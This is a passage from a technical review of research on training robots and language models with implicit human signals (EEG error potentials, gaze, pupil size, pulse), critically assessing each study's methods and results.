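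The placement method assumes that people look longest at whatever they want the ladle to be near. That works when every object is a possible landmark, but not for an obstacle like the green bottle, which people may watch because they want to avoid it. Enough demonstrations might correct the mistake, but the study didn't include anything to avoid, so it didn't test this.

### How much room to leave around a glass

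*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) uses error-related potentials to study obstacle avoidance. The robot can already avoid obstacles, but it has to learn how much room the person wants it to leave. Its path depends on two settings, a safety margin and a "reactivity" that determines how strongly the obstacle bends the path.

In the first experiment, eight people used a joystick to send an arm from side to side past a wine glass. The method works as follows:

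1. **Calibration.** The arm makes about 400 movements with random settings, which takes 40 minutes. Anyone who expects a collision lets go of the joystick, and the arm swings wider. Over both experiments, people did this about 110 times each. A decoder learns to distinguish the half-second of EEG after a release from a half-second of an acceptable movement.
2. **First examples.** The arm makes three or five more movements with random settings. The decoder follows the EEG throughout each movement and gives a probability of error, $p_i$. The movement then gets the weight $w_i=1-p_i$.
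3. **Fitting the reward.** The software looks for the reward function that maximises $\sum_i w_i L_i$, where $L_i$ is the log-likelihood of path $i$ under that function. A path with an error probability of 0.9 counts one ninth as much as a path with 0.1. The reward depends only on the position relative to the glass, so the best area forms a ring around it.
4. **Choosing new settings.** The software searches for the two settings whose path best matches the learned reward. Together with the fitting, this takes 10 to 40 seconds.
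5. **Repetition.** The arm makes its next movement with the new settings, the decoder gives that movement a weight, and the fitting starts again.

Decoding is difficult because the person reacts to a collision before it happens, and the timing of the reaction varies. In the learning stage, the decoder was right 83% of the time when given the relevant part of the recording, and 70% when it searched the whole movement.

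People corrected 60 of 224 movements (27%) before learning and 9 of 336 (3%) afterwards. When five other people had the arm pick up objects and carry them between four places with several obstacles in the way, corrections fell from 21% to 8%. Three initial examples worked as well as five.

It is less clear how much of this improvement came from the EEG. The learned path usually lies between the example paths, and averaging random settings removes most extreme ones even without EEG. Suppose a person rejects the 27% of paths that pass closest to the glass, and the paths' distances from the glass are spread evenly. The average of three random distances would then be too small only 9% of the time, and the average of five only 4%. Batzianoulis and colleagues don't report a comparison in which every path has the same weight, which would have shown how much the EEG contributed.

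Some evidence suggests that the brain signal helped. People with less accurate decoders had to correct the arm more often (a correlation of −0.66), although this figure combines two experiments of different difficulty. The learned paths also differed consistently between people. One participant's paths passed closer to the glass than another's in all four repetitions, which averaging random settings wouldn't produce. However, the recorded paths seem to include the wide swings that followed a joystick release. If so, the algorithm could have learned part of each person's preference from their use of the joystick rather than from the brain signal.

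The researchers ran a control experiment to check whether the brain response came from letting go of the joystick. Participants only watched while somebody else held the joystick, and their response to risky paths was much the same. This is encouraging for people who can't use a joystick, though the researchers didn't test the whole method without one.

The method also needs at least one acceptable example, because the algorithm treats a bad path as a good example with a low weight rather than as something to avoid. If all the weights are 0.1, the best reward function is the same as if they were all 0.9, because multiplying the whole sum by a constant doesn't move its maximum. This did little harm here, since people accepted about three quarters of the random paths, but it could do harm in a task where most early attempts are bad.

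### From pairs of answers to a better chatbot

Language models learn preferences from pairs of answers to the same question. The usual assumption, as in T-REX, is that each answer $y$ to a question $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the difference in scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

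Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. A reward model learns scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the separate reward model. It replaces the score with the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

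where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

A reader's gaze or EEG can help identify the preferred answer, $y_w$. It could also indicate how strong the preference is, which DPO normally ignores. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger) modifies DPO with a signal from readers' eye movements for this reason. Other researchers use gaze for purposes other than inferring preferences, such as helping models understand language (Deng, Prasse and colleagues, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision*).

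### Preferences decoded from EEG during reading

*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) tuned a language model with labels partly derived from EEG. The EEG came from existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The readers were asked to judge whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral, not to compare sentences or say which they liked.

Harada and Oseki turned this into preference data by pairing sentences and treating the positive one as preferred. Their decoder was Llama 3 8B, a language model adapted to output a score. For each word, it received the text and 840 numbers describing the person's EEG while they looked at that word. Harada and Oseki trained it on nine tenths of the labelled sentences, used it to label pairs from the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every sentence had been held out. This produced 3,640 labelled pairs.

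| Input to the decoder | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% |

The EEG probably contained useful information, since the decoder did worse when given random numbers instead. A stricter control would have been to give the decoder real EEG from the wrong sentences.

The study then used DPO and these labels to train GPT-2-large, a small and fairly old language model, to write positive film reviews. Human sentiment ratings were available for only 47 sentences, so the comparison used the same 506 pairs for every kind of feedback. "AI feedback" meant the labels from the text-only decoder. GPT-4o judged which reviews were more positive. By this measure, the model trained with EEG feedback did about as well as, or slightly better than, those trained with human or AI feedback.

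This result provides little evidence about the value of EEG, because the decoder could already label nearly four fifths of the pairs correctly from the text. If the text-only labels work about as well, the brain recordings weren't necessary for this task. The labels also didn't capture readers' preferences. Readers had to judge each review's tone, so the EEG could reflect recognition of that tone, and a reader may enjoy a scathing review. After training, the model sometimes continued even a clearly negative opening with praise. Kiegeland (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, had earlier used eye tracking and DPO for the same kind of task and concluded that eye-tracking feedback can be a valuable signal. Neither result shows whether these signals work for more open-ended preferences.

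### Gaze that nobody recorded

Recording readers' gaze is slow, so some researchers use synthetic gaze, which a model predicts from the text. *Seeing Eye to AI* describes one such method, GazeReward. A frozen network estimates measures such as how long people would look at each word. A small trainable network then converts these estimates into the reward model's internal format, and the reward model receives them with the text.

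The researchers tried several gaze measures and two ways of combining them with the text. For a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, the best versions raised accuracy on two collections of human preferences, from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1 and from 53.3%, barely above chance, to 62.4% on HelpSteer2. On a separate benchmark, accuracy with Mistral 7B rose from 41.2% to 60.5%, which the paper reports as a gain of 47%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so much of this gain only brought accuracy up to chance.

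Synthetic gaze can't reveal anything about a particular reader, because it depends only on the text. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the predicted gaze measures for answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,y_1,y_2,g_1,g_2)=P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

A perfect reward model would gain nothing from them. Two people who disagree about an answer get identical synthetic gaze.

A real reward model with about 6,000 training pairs can still benefit from predicted gaze. The gaze predictor has learned from recordings of people reading other texts, and may help the reward model pick out difficult or surprising words. In that case, the text features that attract people's eyes would also help predict their preferences. But the gain could also come from the gaze predictor's general knowledge of language, or from the extra trainable parts. The main comparison, which uses the same reward model without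 gaze input, can't separate these explanations. A better test would replace the gaze predictor with a similar network not trained on eye movements. The researchers also didn't train a language model with the improved reward models, so whether they would improve a chatbot's answers is unknown.

### Gaze recorded from readers

Only recorded gaze can show whether a reader's eye movements add information beyond the text. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory. For each of about 30 prompts, each participant read and rated two answers in turn, then chose one. The researchers selected answers that contrasted strongly, which should have made the choices easier than usual. Reading patterns differed between preferred and rejected answers, and the reading measures matched the internal attention of language models more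 closely for preferred answers.

These differences don't prove that gaze adds information. Preferred answers might contain text that people would read differently whether or not they preferred it. When several people read the same answer, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues averaged the measures across readers. This reduces noise but also removes the differences between readers that synthetic gaze doesn't capture.

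Chang and colleagues went further in 2026 and used their predictions of readers' choices to tune language models. The data came from 59 online workers, who asked chatbots about topics of their choice, and included 695 pairs of answers. A random forest classifier made the predictions from the length of the question and answers, how long the person spent on each answer, how far they read, and similar measures, but not from the words themselves. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read more of them.

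The researchers then used the predictions to tune eight language models with a variant of DPO. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the last column of the table shows the average improvement over the same models before preference training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' explicit choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |
| Words of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
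| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data made the predictions slightly more accurate but the tuned models worse. Chang and colleagues suspect that the system overfitted to noise in the gaze data, particularly for long answers. The difference between 0.35 and 0.19 is only about twice its standard error, so it shouldn't count heavily against gaze, but there is no sign that gaze improved the tuned models. The mouse may have worked well because people have to scroll through long answers, which shows how far they have read. Gaze contributed more to the predictions when answers were short.

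The accuracies are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the classifier. Accuracy was 61% when they included every measure. Some measures also covered the time when people were filling in their ratings, so they could partly reflect the explicit judgement.

Predicted choices improved the models more than the real ones did, which is odd because the classifier had learned to imitate those real choices. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method. The classifier gave a confidence for each prediction, and the DPO variant put more weight on confident ones. The explicit choices had no confidence scores, so the researchers used ordinary DPO for them. But readers had also rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the gap between two ratings could have measured confidence.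 Without a comparison that weights the explicit choices this way, the table can't show that tracking people's mouse movements is better than asking them.

A small check with human judges supported the general approach. On 30 questions, they rated one model higher overall after it was tuned with gaze and mouse data, while tuning with the text-based predictions made almost no difference. The judges found the answers more relevant but slightly less informative.

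A reward model that needs readers' behaviour is also less practical than an ordinary one, because a person must read each new answer before the model can score it. An ordinary reward model can score millions of new answers without anyone reading them. Chang and colleagues could use their model with DPO because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Synthetic gaze would remove the need for readers, but it would also remove the personal information that makes their behaviour worth recording.

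Eye movements may also reveal what a writer is trying to say. *EyeLLM* (Singh, Torrance and Chukharev, 2025) studies how writers look back at their own text during pauses and uses these looks as a cue to their intended message, so that a language model can suggest a fitting continuation. This is closer to the ladle task than to choosing between answers, because the gaze is evidence of a goal the writer hasn't yet put into words.

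### Trying again until the viewer is satisfied

A system can also act on a decoded preference without retraining. Zhang and colleagues, who decoded satisfaction with generated pictures from EEG, used the result to decide when an image generator should try again. If the decoded probability of satisfaction is below 0.5, a second model criticises the picture and rewrites the prompt, and the generator makes a new picture. The EEG doesn't indicate what is wrong with the picture, so the second model has to guess.

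With GPT-4o as the image generator, the share of pictures that viewers found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. With the weaker Stable Diffusion XL, it rose from 3% to 28%. But extra attempts alone would raise the chance of success. If each GPT-4o picture had an independent 65% chance of satisfying the viewer, at least one of two pictures would do so 88% of the time, and at least one of three 96%. The EEG would still be useful for deciding when to stop. Measuring its contribution would require comparing the loop with one that stops at random after the same average number of attempts.

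The decoder's 81% accuracy also applies to fairly clear cases, because participants rated each picture twice and the researchers discarded pictures with inconsistent ratings. They used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed a button to give the rating. This excluded most of the brain activity related to the finger movement, but the timing of the explicit answer still determined which two seconds of EEG the decoder received. A system for someone who can't press a button would need another way to select those two seconds.

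## Pupil size and other signals of arousal

Pupil size changes with arousal, meaning how alert or agitated a person is, but unlike gaze, it can't show which object the person has in mind. The heartbeat, blood vessels and sweat glands also change with arousal.

### What moves the pupil

Pupil size depends mainly on light. Bækgaard, Petersen and Larsen (2016), in *Separating Components of Attention and Surprise*, report that light changes it by 3 to 4 millimetres and mental events by about 0.5 millimetres, or 15% of normal pupil size. Effort, surprise, emotion and uncertainty all widen the pupil by about this smaller amount. If someone watching the robot arm glances from a dark table to a white cereal box, the change in light can completely hide their pupils' response to a mistake.

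Researchers attribute much of the mental effect on pupil size to the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. It is the cortex's main source of noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), a chemical that makes brain networks more responsive. These cells fire at a steady background rate and in short bursts when something relevant happens. The background rate influences baseline pupil size, and the bursts produce the task-evoked response. In monkeys, the cells fire about 335 milliseconds before the pupil widens, according to *Neuromodulatory Correlates of Pupil Dilation*.

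*Your Eyes Give You Away*, a study of pupils and EEG, describes a theory that strong bursts of firing help people exploit what they are already doing, while a high background rate without bursts encourages them to explore alternatives. If this is right, baseline pupil size could indicate whether a person watching an agent is concentrating, and the task-evoked response could indicate whether the agent has just done something that matters to them.

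Recordings in animals suggest caution about inferring locus coeruleus activity from pupil size. Megemont, McBurney-Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity* that the pupils of mice widened more when the locus coeruleus fired more, but the relationship varied so much that pupil size accurately predicted only a small fraction of the activity from moment to moment. Thompson, Joshi and Gold (2026) report in *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy for modes of locus coeruleus* that, in monkeys, the relationship between baseline and response in the pupil did not predict the same relationship in the locus coeruleus. Someone training an agent only needs to know what the person thinks of the agent, not what the locus coeruleus is doing, but the theory is a less reliable guide to that than it first seems.

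### From the camera to a usable number

The first step is to remove blinks. A closing eyelid covers part of the pupil and makes it look smaller. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore also deleted the 100 milliseconds before each blink and the 150 milliseconds after it. They filled gaps of up to half a second with a straight line.

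Pupil measurements also need correcting for the eye's angle and distance from the camera. A round pupil looks narrower from the side, with its apparent width roughly proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle. When the eye points 20 degrees away from the camera, a 4-millimetre pupil appears about 0.24 millimetres narrower, which is half the size of a typical mental effect. Asking people to keep looking at one point avoids this problem but doesn't work if they need to follow a robot with their eyes. The pupil also looks larger when the head moves closer to the camera. Bækgaard and colleagues corrected for this using the distance between the two eyes in the camera's image.

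Brightness is harder to correct for. In a laboratory, the experimenter can keep it constant. Lehmann and colleagues used a checkerboard with the same average brightness as the grey background, and in another version replaced images with sounds. A robot's surroundings can't be controlled this way, so software has to predict the effect of light and subtract it. Barral (2016) notes in *A short review and primer on pupillometry in human computer interaction applications* that studies in driving simulators suggest this is possible, though the result depends heavily on the procedure. *Blue Sky Effect* examines how context influences pupil size when people freely search a virtual environment, where every glance can change the light reaching the eye.

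The last correction is for the baseline. Bækgaard and colleagues observed that it drifts by about 10% in either direction over 30 to 60 seconds, which is 0.4 millimetres for a 4-millimetre pupil. The corrected response is

$$d(t)=p(t)-\hat\ell(t)-b$$

where $p(t)$ is the measured size after the corrections for position, $\hat\ell(t)$ is the predicted effect of light, and $b$ is the average of $p-\hat\ell$ around the start of the event. Researchers then usually take the mean or the peak of $d(t)$ over a period between 0.5 and 5 seconds after the event.

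In *Auto Detecting Cognitive Events Using Machine Learning on Pupillary Data*, Dang, Kucukosmanoglu and colleagues (2024) recorded 57 people doing four tasks, including mental arithmetic and remembering images. After a new stimulus appeared, pupils on average shrank by 0.12 millimetres in the first second, then widened to 0.10 millimetres above their starting size by the third. Some of the shrinking was a reaction to light, particularly in a task where the screen became brighter when two faces appeared. Some people's pupils hardly shrank at all.

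A neural network then had to identify, from one second of pupil and gaze data, whether a stimulus had just appeared. Its answers correlated with the truth at 0.47 to 0.80, depending on the task. These correlations are good, but the network may have relied partly on the light reflex and on eye movements. It also detected only that something had appeared, and when that something is a robot's own movement, the robot's software already has this information.

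### When the agent acts every second

In Lehmann and colleagues' experiments, the differences in pupil size became reliable between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds after an event and lasted longer than that. If the arm moves once a second, the responses to several movements overlap:

$$d(t)=\sum_k u_k\,h(t-t_k)+\text{noise}$$

Here $t_k$ is the time of movement $k$, $h$ is the typical shape of a response, and $u_k$ is the strength of the person's reaction to that movement. Regression can estimate each $u_k$ if $h$ is known. But the shape varies between people and tasks, and if the assumed shape is wrong, the regression attributes part of a reaction to the wrong movement.

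Eligibility traces are a standard tool for handling delayed rewards in reinforcement learning. Each action leaves a trace that fades at every step, and a reward changes the value of each recent action in proportion to its trace. If the trace keeps 70% of its strength per step, the latest action has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.7 and the one before that 0.49. With a pupil signal, this gives the most credit to an action too recent to have caused the response. The designer would have to delay the trace by about a second or slow the agent down. Lehmann and colleagues left 2.5 to 4 seconds between a choice and its result, a pace about as slow as that of the robot arms in the reaching experiments.

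### Value, relevance and exploration

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether people also use something like an eligibility trace. Participants pressed one of two buttons to move between six states, each represented by a place on the screen, a sound or a picture, and tried to reach a goal. Unknown to them, the software made their first three presses lead to the goal through the same two intermediate states, with a few exceptions to stop people noticing. The researchers then looked at how participants reacted when they next came to the state two steps before the goal.

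In the version with pictures, they repeated the successful choice there 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three versions, their pupils also widened more than on the first visit. The simplest form of Q-learning can't explain this, because a single reward changes only the value of the last action before it. Other participants watched replays of the same sequences and pressed buttons that had no effect. Their pupils didn't show the same difference in that state, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the widening.

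The pupil therefore responded to something a person had learned from one reward. Further analysis suggested that the response followed the prediction error more closely than the value of the state. If so, a person watching an agent would react when the arm unexpectedly gets into a good position, but not while it stays there. Each curve averaged between 19 and 137 responses, so the curves don't show that software could read a single response.

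Pupils also respond to relevance. Barral describes experiments by Oliveira and colleagues in which pupil size differed between relevant and irrelevant search results from about 400 to 500 milliseconds after they appeared. In a study by Jepma and Nieuwenhuis, pupils were wider when people explored new options than when they stuck with one, as the theory of the locus coeruleus predicts. Other studies in Barral's review link wider pupils to mental effort, stress and emotional sounds. A designer therefore has to find out which of these made a watcher's pupils widen.

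### Good and bad surprises

Even if surprise caused the pupils to widen, the size of the response doesn't indicate whether the surprise was pleasant. In Bækgaard and colleagues' experiment, 18 people pressed a key to indicate the direction of an arrow. When neighbouring arrows pointed the other way, pupils widened almost twice as much after a wrong answer as after a right one. In Lehmann and colleagues' experiment, pupils also widened when people reached a state that had previously led to a reward. An agent that treated every dilation as a penalty could therefore learn to avoid the route to the goal, while treating them all as rewards could teach it to make mistakes.

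The meaning of a dilated pupil could even reverse during training. Early on, the arm nearly always fails, so a watcher would be surprised to see it deliver the can. Once the arm usually succeeds, a failure is more surprising. A decoder calibrated on a mostly competent robot might therefore give an untrained one negative feedback for its first success. In some laboratory tasks, a later part of the pupil's response depends on whether the outcome was good, but its timing and direction vary too much between tasks to give a general rule.

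### Disagreeing with a caption

*Do You (Dis)agree With Me?* (Selim, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can detect disagreement from people's eyes and faces. Thirty people viewed 154 captioned photographs and were told that a machine-learning model had written the captions. Half of the captions contained one wrong word, such as "cow" instead of "dog". People took an average of 4.75 seconds to decide whether they agreed with a caption, then gave an explicit answer, which was used as the label.

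The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. General models had no training data from the person being tested, while personal models trained on that person's other answers. "Eyes" includes gaze and pupil measures.

| Input | General model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 50% | 52% |
| Face and eyes | 52% | 54% |
| Eyes | 55% | 57% |
| Eyes, with measures chosen by statistical tests | 57% | 62–63% |
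| Eyes, with the best settings for each person | Not tested | 68.4% |

The 68.4% accuracy is probably too optimistic. Selim and colleagues tried three sets of measures with three time windows, then reported the best of the nine combinations for each person. With about 136 answers per person, an accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If nine equally good combinations varied independently by that much, the best would on average be about 6 points above the mean by luck alone, which is nearly the whole difference between 68.4% and the average of 62.0% for the nine fixed combinations. Luck probably accounts for less than that, because the combinations used the same answers. But a significance test that compares the best result with the others can't rule out luck, because the best of nine would be higher than the rest even if they differed only by chance.

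Selim and colleagues suggest choosing the settings for a new user from a small set of labelled answers. Testing those settings on further answers would give a more reliable figure. They also chose the measures using the whole data set, which may have slightly raised even the 62%.

The study doesn't show how much pupil size contributed, because none of the models used it alone. Variation in pupil size was informative for some people, but none of the four measures that differed across the group involved the pupil. One of the four, the duration of the gaze path, is close to the time people took to answer, which a computer can measure without an eye tracker.

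The captions may have been too subtle to provoke a strong reaction. Most faces stayed neutral throughout, and people missed some of the wrong words. Selim and colleagues conclude from these results that the benefits are unlikely to justify continuously monitoring people's eyes and faces. If an agent used the general model's labels as a reward, right captions would earn only 0.14 more than wrong ones on average. With perfect labels, the difference would be 1.

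### A driver's pulse as a reward

When people are frightened or stressed, their hearts speed up, they sweat more, and the blood vessels in their fingers narrow. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes can measure it. Narrower blood vessels make each pulse wave smaller, which an optical sensor on a finger can detect. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used the size of the pulse wave to train a simulated car.

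Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes. A neural network learned to predict their pulse amplitude from the view through the windscreen. Amplitude was scaled from 0 to 1, with lower values indicating more stress. In one recording, the amplitude began to fall before the driver hit a wall, so a reward based on it could warn the agent before a collision.

During reinforcement learning, no driver was needed, because the network supplied the extra reward $\tilde r$ from the car's camera image. The agent received

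$$\hat r=\lambda r+(1-\lambda)\tilde r$$

where $r$ is the task's own reward. The three tasks rewarded speed, distance from the start, or reaching a goal. A collision cost 10 points and ended the attempt.

In all three tasks, agents with a suitable mixture of the two rewards learned faster than agents with the task's reward alone. McDuff and Kapoor show this as learning curves averaged over ten runs and don't give a single figure for the gain. A weight of $\lambda=0.25$ on the task's reward worked well, with the other three quarters on the predicted pulse. With too little weight on the task, the car stayed safe by hardly moving. The researchers also tried a changing weight, $\lambda=1-1/N$, where $N$ is the number of the attempt. The car at first learned only to avoid stress, and by the 50th attempt the pulse had a weight of 2%. In the speed task, the changing weight produced longer drives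 without a collision than the fixed weight did.

It is less certain that the pulse was responsible. Because $\tilde r$ is never negative, the agent earns a bonus for every step without a collision, whatever the network has learned. The main experiments used the network for one driver, whose typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.189 on new images, compared with 0.339 for random predictions. McDuff and Kapoor don't explain how they made the random predictions. If these were spread evenly between 0 and 1, they had a variance of 1/12, and predicting 0.5 every time would have given an error of

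$$\sqrt{0.339^2-\tfrac{1}{12}}\approx 0.178$$

which is slightly better than the network. By the same calculation, the networks for two of the other drivers were clearly better than a constant prediction, and McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' models.

They did compare the pulse with a simpler reward, $1-e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. This reward also gives a bonus at every step, but the agent with the predicted pulse did better in the speed task, which suggests that the network's output contained something useful. However, the simpler reward reaches 0.95 at a distance of 3 and barely changes beyond that, so it isn't a very demanding comparison. A constant bonus of the same average size would have been a more direct test. The later driving system of Zhuang and colleagues has much the same design, but it subtracts a predicted EEG response, so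 its extra term can't act as a bonus for surviving.

### Pupils alongside other signals

A search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no agent trained on pupil size alone. *Towards personalized human AI interaction* (Shih, Jangraw and colleagues, 2017) came closest, training a simulated car with labels based on pupil, EEG and gaze signals. The car had to follow another vehicle at a safe distance and slow down near objects that interested its passenger.

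The labels came from an earlier experiment in which people rode through virtual streets and counted objects of one category, such as grand pianos. For each object they looked at, a classifier received the EEG from 0.1 to 1 second afterwards, the pupil size over 3 seconds and the time spent looking. Software then compared pictures of the objects, corrected labels that didn't fit and extended the rest to objects the person hadn't seen. In the talk *Your eyes give you away*, Sajda (2017) reports that a system of this kind raised the median precision of a search from 25% to 97%.

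The car received 3 points near an object labelled interesting and lost 1 point near one labelled uninteresting. If $s$ is the share of interesting objects that the system labels correctly and $c$ the share of uninteresting ones, the average rewards differ by

$$\big[3s-(1-s)\big]-\big[3(1-c)-c\big]=4(s+c-1)$$

This is four times the reward gap for a mistake decoder. For eight of the ten people, it was between 2.4 and 4.0, and the car learned to keep interesting objects in view longer. For the other two, it was 0.13 and 0.04 because the system had labelled nearly everything interesting, and the car didn't learn the preference. On average, interesting objects stayed in view about 20% longer than uninteresting ones.

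The software generated each label at random using the person's error rates from the earlier data, so the labels didn't record anyone's pupil response to this car's driving. The car's input also already marked the two kinds of object differently. People had counted objects in a category that the experimenters assigned, so the labels are better evidence of attention to a target than of personal taste. Shih and colleagues didn't train a car without the pupil data, so the contribution of that data is unknown. Sajda reports that brain and eye signals complemented each other, but the eye signals included looking time as well as pupil size. Lapborisuth (2021) also combined all three signals to detect when people turn their attention to something, and reached AUCs of 0.79 and 0.77 in two conditions. The EEG signal came before the pupil signal, so waiting for the pupil signal would slow an agent down.

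A more modest use for the pupil would be to indicate how far to trust another signal. Suppose an EEG decoder is right 80% of the time when the watcher's baseline pupil size suggests concentration and 60% of the time otherwise. If the labels' errors are independent, the best weight for a label that is right with probability $q$ is

$$w=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is 1.39 for the first kind of label and 0.41 for the second. The agent should therefore give labels from an attentive watcher about 3.4 times as much weight. This avoids the problem of good and bad surprises, because the EEG supplies the verdict.

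*Your Eyes Give You Away* offers some support for the idea, reporting that changes in pupil size before a stimulus correlate with the EEG response after it. But the accuracies in this example are invented, and a real test would have to show that pupil size improves on the decoder's own confidence. The baseline also changes over a session. Bækgaard and colleagues measured pupils about 5% above average during a practice round and 2% below it afterwards. If an engineer set the weights during calibration, the system might later mistake a watcher who had got used to the task for one who had stopped paying attention.

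## Why the signals are hard to interpret

A person's pupils may widen because a robot arm hit a bottle, because it unexpectedly missed, or because somebody opened the door. EEG and gaze signals also have several possible causes. Software that treats a signal as proof of a particular judgement makes what neuroscientists call a reverse inference. Experiments usually show that people who see a mistake tend to produce a certain brain response, but an agent has to infer from the response whether the person saw a mistake.

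Let $J$ mean that the person judges a movement to be wrong, and $S$ that the decoder reports an error. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(J\mid S)}{P(\text{not }J\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid J)}{P(S\mid \text{not }J)}\times\frac{P(J)}{P(\text{not }J)}$$

The last factor explains why most alarms are false once mistakes become rare. The factor before it depends on what else can set off the decoder. Suppose the decoder reports an error after 75% of mistakes and 15% of ordinary correct movements, but also after 75% of correct movements that surprise the watcher. If the calibration session contains no surprising correct movements, an alarm during calibration multiplies the odds of a mistake by 5. If 30% of correct movements in the real task are surprising, the decoder will flag 33% of all correct movements, and an alarm will multiply the odds by only 2.3. The agent will also be as likely to be penalised for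 a clever detour as for a collision. More calibration data of the same kind won't help, because it will also lack surprising correct movements.

### Error or surprise

Mistakes are often rare and unexpected, but a rare or unexpected event need not be a mistake. *EgoOddball* (2026), on detecting robot failures, treats rarity, violated expectation and error as separate targets. It suggests experiments that vary whether an event is expected independently of whether it is correct. For the robot arm, this would require four kinds of movement:

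| Movement | Response if the brain signals surprise | Response if the brain signals mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The arm takes its usual route to the can | No | No |
| The arm takes an unusual route that also works | Yes | No |
| The arm drops the can, as it has on every attempt | No | Yes |
| A reliable arm suddenly drops the can | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary calibration consists mostly of the movements in the first and last rows, because the machine rarely makes mistakes. On these movements, a decoder that detected only surprise would do as well as one that detected only mistakes.

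The simplest way to check whether the brain responds to mistakes only because they are rare is to make them more common. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe experiments with error rates of 40% and 50%, in which the response was smaller than usual but otherwise similar. They conclude that rarity affects the response but can't fully explain it.

*Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (Pezzetta, Nicolardi and Tidoni, 2018) measured brain responses when errors were more common than successes. In virtual reality, 25 people watched an arm that appeared to be their own reach for a glass and miss in 70 of 100 attempts. Pezzetta's doctoral thesis reports results for the 23 with usable data. Shortly after the arm stopped moving, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp averaged 1.8 microvolts for misses and 3.5 for successful grasps, the usual negative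 shift after an error. Theta rhythms were also stronger after misses. But a later positive wave, which normally helps distinguish errors from correct actions, was about the same size for both (5.5 and 5.2 microvolts).

A decoder that learned from rare mistakes may rely partly on the later wave, which would be least useful at the start of training, when the agent makes most of its mistakes. Calibrating the decoder with several error rates should reduce the problem.

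The experiment separates mistakes from rare events more clearly than from surprising ones. People have seen hands pick up glasses all their lives, so twenty minutes of misses may not have changed what they expected. *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency* (2015) found a similar persistence in behaviour. People responded more slowly just after seeing a supposed partner make an error, whether the partner was wrong 50% or 80% of the time.

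Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, manipulated what people expected. The 33 people in their analysis watched a fictitious player follow a ball hidden under one of two moving shells. In half of the trials, they saw the ball switch shells and believed that the player had almost certainly missed the switch. They then tended to expect a wrong choice, so a correct one was surprising. The player was right half the time in every condition, so errors were as common as correct choices.

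In the 2020 study, a brain wave about 160 milliseconds after the choice was larger when people expected the outcome less. The effect was small and did not appear in the later wave, at about 335 milliseconds, where the researchers had predicted it, so it needs replication. In an earlier experiment with the same game, Kobza and Bellebaum had found a larger response to unexpected correct choices than to expected errors. Still, the two experiments make it hard to assume that a decoder will classify an unexpected success as a success. *Slip or fallacy?*, a 2023 study of pianists by the same laboratory, suggests that expectation may fully explain the apparent effect of errors in observed actions.

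The disagreement is partly about whether the brain computes a signed or an unsigned prediction error. In reinforcement learning, the prediction error $\delta_t$ is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. If the brain response follows $|\delta_t|$ instead, it shows only how far the outcome was from what was expected. The pupil's response does not reliably indicate the sign of the error.

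Some evidence for the unsigned version comes from experiments in which people received feedback about their own situation. In *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* (2014), people produced a larger negative wave when they learned that they had avoided a loss than when they learned that they had lost, though avoiding a loss is better. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (2018) describes two other studies in which the wave followed surprise, but offers a different explanation. In its own experiment, the wave reflected how much information a card gave people, even though both card colours were equally likely. If watching a robot has the same effect, the wave might appear when a movement reveals where the robot's arm is going, whether or not the person approves.

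How much the response reflects error and how much it reflects surprise probably varies by task and by part of the response. A decoder combines whichever parts worked during calibration, so a researcher needs to test each new decoder on surprising good outcomes and on expected mistakes.

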